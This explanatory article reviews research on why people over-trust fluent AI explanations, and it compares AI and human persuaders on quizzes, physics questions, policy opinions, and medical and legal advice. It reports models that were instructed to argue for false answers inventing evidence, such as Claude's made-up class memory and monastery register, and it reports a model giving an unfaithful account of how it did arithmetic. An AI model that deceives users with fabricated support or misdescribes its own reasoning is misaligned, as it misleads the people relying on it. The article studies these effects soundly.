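# Why fluent AI explanations can win more trust than human ones, even when the AI is wrong

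## What does it mean to trust an explanation too much?

Over-trust means accepting an AI's answer or explanation even though it is wrong. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and explain their answers in ordinary language. Users often cannot check an answer directly and rely on the explanation that comes with it. Researchers have compared these explanations with ones that people write. In several experiments, participants accepted an answer more often when a model generated the argument for it than when a person wrote one, even when the answer was false. In other experiments, the model's arguments had no such advantage.

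A case from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, shows how people can come to trust an explanation too much. A beginner had written a short C++ program that asks for a position in a list of ten numbers and a new value to store there. If the position was outside the list, the program should have printed a message and stopped, but it crashed instead. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put the beginner's question to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

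ChatGPT's answer located the bug in the program's second test, which catches bad positions ("less than 0 or at least 10"). It gave a reason, recommended changing "or" to "and", and supplied the new code. It ended by noting that the new test would succeed only for a number both below 0 and at least 10, "which is not possible". That is true, and it means the advice is wrong, because the changed program could never reach its exit. The human answer was a few lines long and located the bug in the first test, "at least 0 or less than 10". Every number passes that test, so the program writes outside the list and crashes. Changing that "or" to "and" fixes the bug.

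GPT-3.5 is several generations older than current models, and this case doesn't show how often they make mistakes. But the wrong answer has the same parts as a good one, and a beginner who confuses "or" with "and" has little knowledge to check them against.

### Where the explanation comes from

Developers train a language model on data rather than programming it line by line, and during training it learns its own strategies. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, these strategies lie in the billions of computations behind every word the model writes. The model produces text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next.

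A model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer. As Sarkar (2024) describes in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, when a user asks why the model gave an answer, the system runs the model again on the conversation so far to produce more text. This process doesn't look up the training data, parameters or internal activity that led to the answer. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single request may change the wording of both, but it adds no such look-up. Sarkar proposes calling this kind of text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the thing it explains.

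Sarkar's title now looks too strong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a model's explanation of its own answer with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In every model family tested, the model's own explanation was the better guide to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that such privileged access to a model's own workings is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. So an explanation can carry information about the model, but it is still new text rather than a readout of the model's workings, and readers can't tell from its wording how much of that information it contains.

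### Convincing, faithful, right

Plausibility, faithfulness and correctness are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's answer, and correctness is a property of the answer rather than the explanation.

Plausibility depends on who is reading. ChatGPT's diagnosis of the C++ program may convince the beginner who asked, while an experienced programmer would question the last sentence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where technical vocabulary may persuade a patient but not a doctor. Correctness is the same for every reader, and anyone can run the program with the position 12 to see whether it stops as it should.

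The clearest example of an unfaithful explanation comes from Anthropic's researchers, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path of computation estimates the rough size of the result, another determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method children learn at school, which is to add the units and carry the 1. The answer is right and the explanation is plausible, but it describes a valid method that the model didn't use.

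A wrong answer can also come with a faithful explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia because its computation relies on the city's size, and its explanation cites that. The explanation is faithful, but the answer is wrong because the capital is Canberra. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore doesn't settle whether the answer is correct. Over-trust in an answer concerns its correctness, but over-trust in an explanation can also mean mistaking it for a true account of how the model works. The reader of the sum makes that mistake even though they get the arithmetic right.

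### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether a person adopts or rejects the AI's answer. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warned that research on explainable AI risked measuring one and reporting the other. A person can have one without the other. Someone may distrust a system but use its answer anyway because they have nothing better. Someone else may report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them, a possibility that Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

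In a small experiment with 27 participants, seeing an AI's explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave participants visual puzzles with a missing panel and recorded each person's answer three times. Participants got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence at these three stages, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. A researcher who had asked only about confidence would have recorded an improvement, although confidence in one's own answer is not quite the same as trust in the AI.

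### Three ways of counting

Studies of reliance count different things. Three rates matter most for what follows:

- compliance rate = cases in which a person ends up choosing the answer the adviser argued for ÷ all cases in which the adviser argued for an answer
- error recovery = wrong AI answers that a person rejects and replaces with the right one ÷ all wrong AI answers
- false trust rate = wrong AI answers that a person judges correct ÷ all AI answers that the person judges correct

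The first, the compliance rate, is the main measure in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which advisers argued for answers to two-option quiz questions. The rate includes people who would have chosen the same answer without advice. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so an adviser with no influence would still have about 70% compliance when arguing for right answers and 30% when arguing for wrong ones. The adviser's influence is the difference from those figures. Such studies therefore need a group without an adviser, or they need to record each person's answer before the advice arrives, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did.

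Cohen and colleagues use error recovery, which is a stricter measure than it seems. When a question has more than two options, a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer but then picks another wrong one does not count as having recovered from the error.

The false trust rate comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Its denominator includes only the answers a person accepted, so a very suspicious reader can keep the rate low while rejecting most of the correct answers. The rate also changes with the AI's accuracy, even when the reader's habits stay the same.

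### A worked example

A hypothetical reader judges 100 AI answers, 60 of which are right. Without explanations, the reader accepts 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 95% and 70%. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any experiment of this type.

| Right answers among 100 | Explanations shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust rate |
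|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | no | 42 | 20 | 62 | 32.3% |
| 60 | yes | 57 | 28 | 69 | 32.9% |
| 30 | no | 21 | 35 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 30 | yes | 28.5 | 49 | 49.5 | 63.2% |

A judgement is correct when the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The first row has 42 plus 20 correct judgements, or 62. Explanations raise the total to 69, so they would look like a success in a study that reported only this total. But the reader now accepts 28 wrong answers instead of 20. The false trust rate barely changes, because the number of accepted answers has grown along with the number of accepted errors.

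If only 30 of the 100 answers are right and the reader's habits do not change, the same explanations lower the score from 56 to 49.5. If 95 are right, the explanations raise the score from 69 to almost 92, but the reader accepts 3.5 of the five wrong answers instead of 2.5.

Explanations raise acceptance of right answers by 25 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 20. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the score improves when 25 × *p* is larger than 20 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 20/45, about 44%. Persuasive explanations can therefore help or harm the same reader, depending on how often the AI is right. This assumes that accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does twice the damage, as it might with a drug dose, the explanations do slightly more harm than good even when 60 of 100 answers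 are right, because the reader accepts 15 more right answers but also 8 more wrong ones, which count as 16.

The explanations in this example help the reader a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap between the acceptance of each widens from 20 points to 25. But they also make the reader more willing to accept any answer, and when the AI is mostly wrong, this second effect outweighs the first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes formally separating how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. Without that separation, Fok and Weld observe in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a better score may reflect either better judgement or blind trust in an AI that happened to be right most of the time.

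*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result close to the example. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%. But the effect on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell the two apart.

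In any experiment on over-trust, some share of the AI's answers must be right, and the experimenter usually picks that share. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because with a near-perfect AI even people who accept everything look like good judges. Cohen and colleagues used six right and four wrong in their later studies. These are sensible choices for studying how people handle errors, but the resulting scores don't measure how accurate users of a given model would be in practice.

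### Whose mistake, and whose name on it

The wrong answers in these studies have different sources. In an assigned-answer experiment, the researchers tell the adviser, human or AI, which answer to argue for. Liu and colleagues paired quiz takers with a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for each success. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. On trivia questions, the model's instructions contained the correct answer and told it to pretend, if asked, that it was steering towards the truth. One question was whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, which he did. A human persuader arguing for the false answer claimed that the ship was the "terrier", named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude named HMS *Endeavour* and supported this with an invented memory of a history of science class.

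Because the person and the model get the same task, this design allows a fair comparison of how well each persuades. It can't show how often a model misleads people without being told to, so researchers who want to know that have to study a model's ordinary mistakes. Cohen and colleagues used a model's answers unaltered and controlled the number of errors only by choosing which puzzles to show. Palod and colleagues used wrong answers that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had given to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But in one of their conditions, a second model wrote the explanation under instructions to argue that the answer was correct, so only the answer itself was an ordinary mistake. In about a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, there was no working AI, only advice that the researchers had made to look like an AI's.

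"AI explanations win more trust" could mean that models write more convincing prose or that readers defer to anything labelled "AI". Researchers can test the first possibility by hiding the source, and the second by showing the same text under different labels. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experimental design that can test both. Participants see financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, with its true label, a false label or no label.

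Labelling information as human or AI changes how people respond to it, but not always in the same direction. Participants in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* rated advice as more reliable and more empathic when it was labelled as written by a human, and *Label Over Logic?* (2026) also found higher trust under a human label than under an AI one. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people making judgements about Olympic sport were slightly more confident in their own assessment when the information was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "expert".

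Persuasion seems to depend less on the label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about public policies moved readers' views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the effects of messages labeled as AI-written and human-written differed by only about one point, which was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues' study allowed a similar, unplanned comparison. Among quiz takers who had chatted with a person, 51% of those who gave an opinion thought their partner was an AI. The study found no clear difference in compliance between them and those who guessed correctly, but the researchers warn that this part of the study had little statistical power and could have missed a modest effect.

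## Who changes more minds in conversation, an AI or a person?

In two experiments, a language model and human persuaders argued for answers they had been assigned to factual questions. In both, the model convinced more participants than the humans did, whether the answer was true or false. The human persuaders were members of the public with no special training, so these results don't show that the model would beat skilled persuaders. A third group of researchers has since tested newer models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

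### A quiz with bonuses

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They assigned 354 as persuaders and 888 as quiz takers. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a text chat, half with a human persuader and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. Everyone earned £5, and the 50 most persuasive human persuaders and 75 of the most accurate quiz takers earned £10 more, so both groups had a reason to do well.

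Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were true-or-false trivia. Others offered the right answer and an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or "The Ballet of the Swan". A third kind asked for a forecast two weeks ahead, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix. On each question, the persuader argued for a randomly chosen answer. Human persuaders and Claude both saw the right answers to the first two kinds. For forecasts, they saw the recent trend, which the researchers treated as the right answer when calculating compliance. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

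| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders | No persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | – |
| Compliance rate, arguing for right answers | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Compliance rate, arguing for wrong answers | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Quiz accuracy, persuader arguing for right answers | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Quiz accuracy, persuader arguing for wrong answers | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

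All three differences in compliance between Claude and the human persuaders are statistically significant. The compliance and accuracy figures don't match exactly because accuracy on the forecasts depended on what happened, and 4 of the 18 trends did not hold.

People working alone got 70.2% of the quiz questions right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones, while human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction. Each persuader was randomly assigned about as many wrong answers as right ones to defend, so the two effects nearly cancel. Averaging them gives about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, so Claude's greater persuasiveness did not improve accuracy overall.

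Claude's lead over people was 10.3 points for wrong answers and 3.5 for right ones. Some of that difference comes from the scale, because a persuader had about 70 points to gain when arguing for wrong answers and only about 30 when arguing for right ones, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model was especially good at deceiving. Liu and colleagues also analysed individual answers, leaving out 12 questions that more than 90% of the people working alone got right. They compared the odds of compliance, meaning the chance that a quiz taker complies divided by the chance that they don't. By this measure Claude's two leads were almost the same size, with odds 1.54 times those of the human persuaders for right answers and 1.64 times for wrong ones.

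Leaving out the easy questions also weakened the evidence for Claude's lead on right answers. Average compliance was then 85.3% with Claude and 82.6% with people. This difference was no longer significant, although the analysis of individual answers still found a significant one. Claude's lead on wrong answers stayed at about ten points and was significant in every check, so the evidence for it is stronger.

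In a follow-up experiment, 374 new participants chatted with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 worked alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. The researchers did not recruit new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the kinds of question that both experiments included. Overall compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with people. When persuaders argued for right answers, it was 91.9% and 89.8%. Neither difference was significant. When they argued for wrong answers, compliance was significantly higher with DeepSeek (34.7%) than with people (28.2%).

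The 6.5-point gap is weak support for an AI advantage. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to DeepSeek or a person, so the gap could partly reflect differences between two groups recruited at different times. The comparison between DeepSeek and people working alone is stronger because it did use random assignment. Accuracy was 75.3% without a persuader, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for right answers and 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. DeepSeek could clearly mislead people, but it is less certain whether it did so better than a person could.

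### Harder questions and a newer model

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions that people often get wrong when they rely on intuition, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). In the first of their four experiments, students averaged 49% on such questions, no better than guessing.

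The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with people. Participants first answered the questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with "an advisor" who argued for an assigned answer. After each conversation, which lasted up to five minutes, the participant answered again and saw the correct answer. The researchers also varied how often the advisor was right in the first four conversations, to study the effect of a track record. After exclusions, 140 people completed the last conversation with GPT-5 and 123 completed it with another participant.

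Across all conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a person. Jones and colleagues call this measure, which is the same as the compliance rate, the persuader's success. It includes conversations in which the adviser argued for the answer the participant already held, so little persuasion was needed. First conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant are a cleaner test, because the adviser had no track record yet. In those, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and people 50%, although the human figure comes from only 56 conversations.

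In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participants, who had been 90% confident on average. The adviser's claims were true about half the time.

| Success in the last conversation | Claim true | Claim false | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

Both GPT-5 and the human advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage seems to have been about twice as large for the humans. But the difference between the two advantages was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and GPT-5's own advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). With about 65 conversations behind each percentage, the experiment is too small to show whether being right matters less for a model than for a person. Still, GPT-5 talked participants out of a correct answer 63% of the time,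 about as often as human advisers persuaded them of a true one.

That 63% is not directly comparable with the 45.7% for Claude, because Claude's figure includes people who would have picked the wrong answer anyway. In the last conversation with GPT-5, participants counted only if they changed their minds. The incentives also differed. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so their participants had less reason to resist.

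Participants were not assigned to GPT-5 or a person fully at random. Of the 141 participants originally in the GPT-5 group, 66 had been meant for a human adviser but were moved when no partner turned up within three minutes. GPT-5's lead remained when the researchers left these people out.

### How strong were the human opponents?

The human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiment were other participants, who had just answered the same questions and often got them wrong. They did not choose their side, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against their own earlier answer. This made almost no difference on average in the last conversation, where advisers succeeded 50% of the time when they defended their own answer and 48% when they argued against it.

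The human average combines advisers who defended their own answer with advisers who argued against it. Those who argued against their own answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned claim was true and 26% when it was false. Those who defended their own answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time. People did worst when they had to defend a false claim that they knew or believed to be false, which lowers the human score for false claims. But even advisers who believed the false claim they were defending succeeded less often than GPT-5, at 43% against 63%. Each human figure comes from roughly 30 conversations, so it is only a rough guide.

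Some human advisers also failed to do the task, but that had too little effect to explain GPT-5's lead. Human advisers gave up their position in 6.4% of conversations, whereas GPT-5 did so in none of 702. In 9.1% of conversations, the human adviser did not argue for the assigned answer. Among first and last conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant, excluding both kinds of failure raises the human success rate from 59% to 64% for true claims and from 34% to 37% for false ones.

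Lack of knowledge is a bigger problem for people. Even when they had the true answer to defend, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". In the quiz, human and AI persuaders both saw the right answers, but they didn't have the same details at hand. One item falsely stated that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. When a quiz taker asked a human persuader whether the name was Luther Martin or Martin Luther, the persuader replied "Luther Martin". When another asked Claude which historical documents supported its version, Claude cited the register of the Augustinian monastery in Erfurt, which it said listed him as "Brother Luther".

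So neither experiment shows how a model compares with a person who knows the subject. A physics teacher would explain the helium balloon better than most participants could. But the results do apply to the common situation where someone could ask either a chatbot or a friend who knows no more than they do.

### Four times as many words

GPT-5's messages had a median length of 237 characters, compared with 56 for the human advisers' messages. The pauses between messages were about the same, 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 32 for people, so GPT-5 delivered roughly four times as much text in the same time. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders wrote 14.

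The difference in length makes it hard to credit the model with better explanations. A ten-word reply has little room for a reason, an example or an answer to an objection. If people had written as much as the model, they might have persuaded as many. Neither experiment varied message length while holding everything else fixed, so neither can separate the effect of what the model wrote from the effect of how much it wrote. The distinction matters less for over-trust in practice, because chatbots do write at length and people in a chat window usually don't.

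### Participants knew it was an AI

Jones and colleagues did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or a model, but at the end 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 and 91% of those who had talked to Claude correctly judged that it was an AI. In effect, most participants were comparing a known AI with a partner they weren't sure about. Some may have changed their minds because they expected an AI to know more about physics or trivia, rather than because its arguments were better.

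If deference to AI explained most of the models' lead, human advisers should have been more persuasive when participants mistook them for an AI. About half of the participants who talked to people made that mistake, which allows a partial check. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, persuasion rates were 51% and 47% for the two beliefs, a difference that chance could easily explain. The similar comparison in the quiz found no clear difference either.

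The check has a weakness, because participants decided for themselves whether they were talking to an AI. Someone who suspects that an AI wrote two clumsy lines of text may not defer to it as they would to a fluent AI. The GPT-5 group doesn't help, because only nine people in it thought the model was a person. The evidence therefore counts against a large effect of the AI label alone, but it doesn't rule out that a recognisable AI style adds to the effect of the arguments.

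### Against expert persuaders

Earlier comparisons with professionals used written messages instead of conversations. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

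*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of persuasion in conversation. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. These policy questions have no right answer, so the results can't show how often people accept errors.

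The human persuaders had many more advantages than those in the other two experiments. Some were the best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. Others were debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and averaged eight hours of paid research. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

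| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Debaters moved opinions nearly twice as far as random members of the public, which confirms that skill mattered and that the ordinary people in the other two experiments were a weak comparison for the AI. But the models were more persuasive than every group, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person,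 depending on the group.

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, which was not significant.

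In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the models to about the debaters' message length and speed, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

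This tests the effect of length, which the two experiments on factual questions did not, though only for political opinions. At equal length and speed, the models were as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world but no more so. The restriction made the models 4.2 points less persuasive, about half of their 8.2-point lead over random members of the public. A restricted model would therefore probably still be more persuasive than an untrained person, though by a smaller margin. This estimate combines results from different experiments, and nobody has tested it directly.

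The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more of these claims changed more opinions, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The policy questions have no right answer, but this result is still relevant to over-trust because participants accepted false supporting facts along with true ones.

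A fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

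The format suited the models because the conversations took place in text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared passages or type while they waited for a reply. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts, such as a doctor who messages a patient. A doctor would also be an expert on the subject, whereas the debaters and canvassers were experts in persuasion.

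## Do written AI explanations win more trust than written expert ones?

In most comparisons of written explanations, readers rated the AI's text at least as highly as a human expert's, though programmers did not. The AI did this well even though writing removes some of the advantages it has in conversation. Speed no longer matters, because an expert can take days over a paragraph, and there are no objections to answer. The human writers in these studies were also stronger than the quiz partners, because they were mostly programmers, doctors and lawyers who knew the subject. The researchers did not always check which text was accurate, so it is harder to say whether readers were wrong to trust the AI.

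### Programmers preferred the human answer

The two earliest comparisons used such old models that they are now more useful as evidence about readers than about AI. In one of them, the study that included the beginner's C++ program, Kabir and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions in 2023. Two of the researchers checked each sentence against the accepted human answer, official documentation and other online sources. They counted an answer as correct only if they found no error of fact, concept, code or terminology, so one wrong term was enough to fail an answer whose code worked. By this strict standard, 52% of the answers contained misinformation.

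Twelve programmers (eleven students and one software engineer) then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. For each question, they read both answers in random order and in the same format, rated them, and chose the one they preferred. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions. They could run the code or search the web, but not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They completed about five questions each on average, which produced 56 pairs of ratings.

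The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated human answers 4.41 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, and found the human answers more useful and more concise. So this study found no AI advantage, but it became well known because 77% of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers did prefer contained misinformation.

ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so someone who worked through all eight and chose its answers without regard to correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. The programmers' figure was 77%, but they preferred ChatGPT in only about 20 cases, so the difference is roughly three answers. The programmers who chose ChatGPT's answers were not avoiding its errors, but there is little evidence that they favoured wrong answers.

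Preferring an answer is also different from believing it, because a programmer may like an answer's layout while suspecting a mistake in the code. Missed errors are a more direct measure of belief, and 39% of the time the programmers failed to recognise that an answer was wrong, even though each had tested code from at least one answer on their own computer. In interviews afterwards, seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, although with only twelve participants they could easily have overlooked one.

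The programmers also correctly identified ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time, from its formal language, structure and odd mistakes, so they may have rated it lower partly because they knew ChatGPT had written it.

### Patients' questions

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, compared an AI's answers to medical questions with doctors' answers. The journal NEJM AI published the paper a year later as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, the model family that preceded the first ChatGPT, answer the same questions.

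Four doctors from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers rated an answer high-accuracy if no doctor said "no" and at most two said "maybe", and low-accuracy if most of the doctors said "maybe" or "no". The high-accuracy group contained 56% of the answers, and the low-accuracy group 44%. An answer with three "maybe" votes and one "yes" went into the low-accuracy group, so that group includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones.

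From this material, the researchers selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 by doctors. In each of three experiments, about 100 members of the public read ten randomly chosen answers. In the first, participants tried to tell who had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In the second, 96 participants rated the answers without knowing the source.

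| | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on every measure, but only the difference in understanding was significant. Participants were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of advice.

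Shekar and colleagues conclude that people over-trust AI answers, but one of their own checks weakens that conclusion. The four doctors who judged accuracy knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other doctors later rated the AI's and the HealthTap doctors' answers without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness. Three of the original doctors, who knew the source, rated the AI's answers clearly lower. If doctors who can't see the source find the two sets about equally accurate, the public isn't obviously wrong to trust them equally.

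The comparison between the two groups of AI answers is more reliable, because a general prejudice against AI would not explain why the first doctors doubted some answers and approved others. Members of the public accepted 87% of the doubted answers as valid, nearly as many as the 95% of approved answers they accepted. The public was poor at telling better medical advice from worse, so people are likely to over-trust bad advice, whoever wrote it.

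The doctors' writing may explain part of the AI's lead. The doctors had typed short replies on a website, often carelessly. One advised a football player about tape that "doesnt roll up on itself", and another began by copying the patient's question. The AI's replies were tidier and slightly shorter, averaging 40 to 44 words against the doctors' 47. Length therefore can't explain the result, though it might in the conversations where models wrote several times as much as people.

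One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered "No" and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and doctors treat it by draining the air through a tube between the ribs. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed". This answer is easy to read and sounds careful, but a patient who believed it could pursue the wrong operation.

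### Legal advice without a name on it

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, gave the human side more expertise and more time. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real requests from an online forum. A lawyer who specialised in the area answered each question in a short paragraph, sometimes after days or weeks. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. The lawyers did not see its answers or know what the study was about, although one of them co-wrote the paper.

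In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK each read all 18 cases, half of the cases with a lawyer's advice and half with the model's. They rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Among the 50 participants who did not know the source of each text, the model's advice scored 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The other 50 saw who had written each text, and their ratings of the two hardly differed. The researchers repeated the version without sources with 78 new people, and the model's lead was smaller but again significant, at 7.08 to 6.82.

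The advantage is repeatable but small, between a quarter and half a point on a nine-point scale. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so greater length does not explain the advantage. They were also harder to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken complicated language as a sign of quality, but they did not test this.

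They also did not check whether the advice was correct. In one published example, a homeowner was building a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and demanded plain timber. The model's advice was to comply. The planning lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't normally restrict its colour or material. There are exceptions, such as listed buildings and conservation areas. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed the model's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

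In another case, a driver received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of something called the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model accepted the name and explained that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which prohibits breaking a traffic order that applies to a particular road. Both answers sound confident and cite section numbers, so a reader without legal training has no easy way to choose between them.

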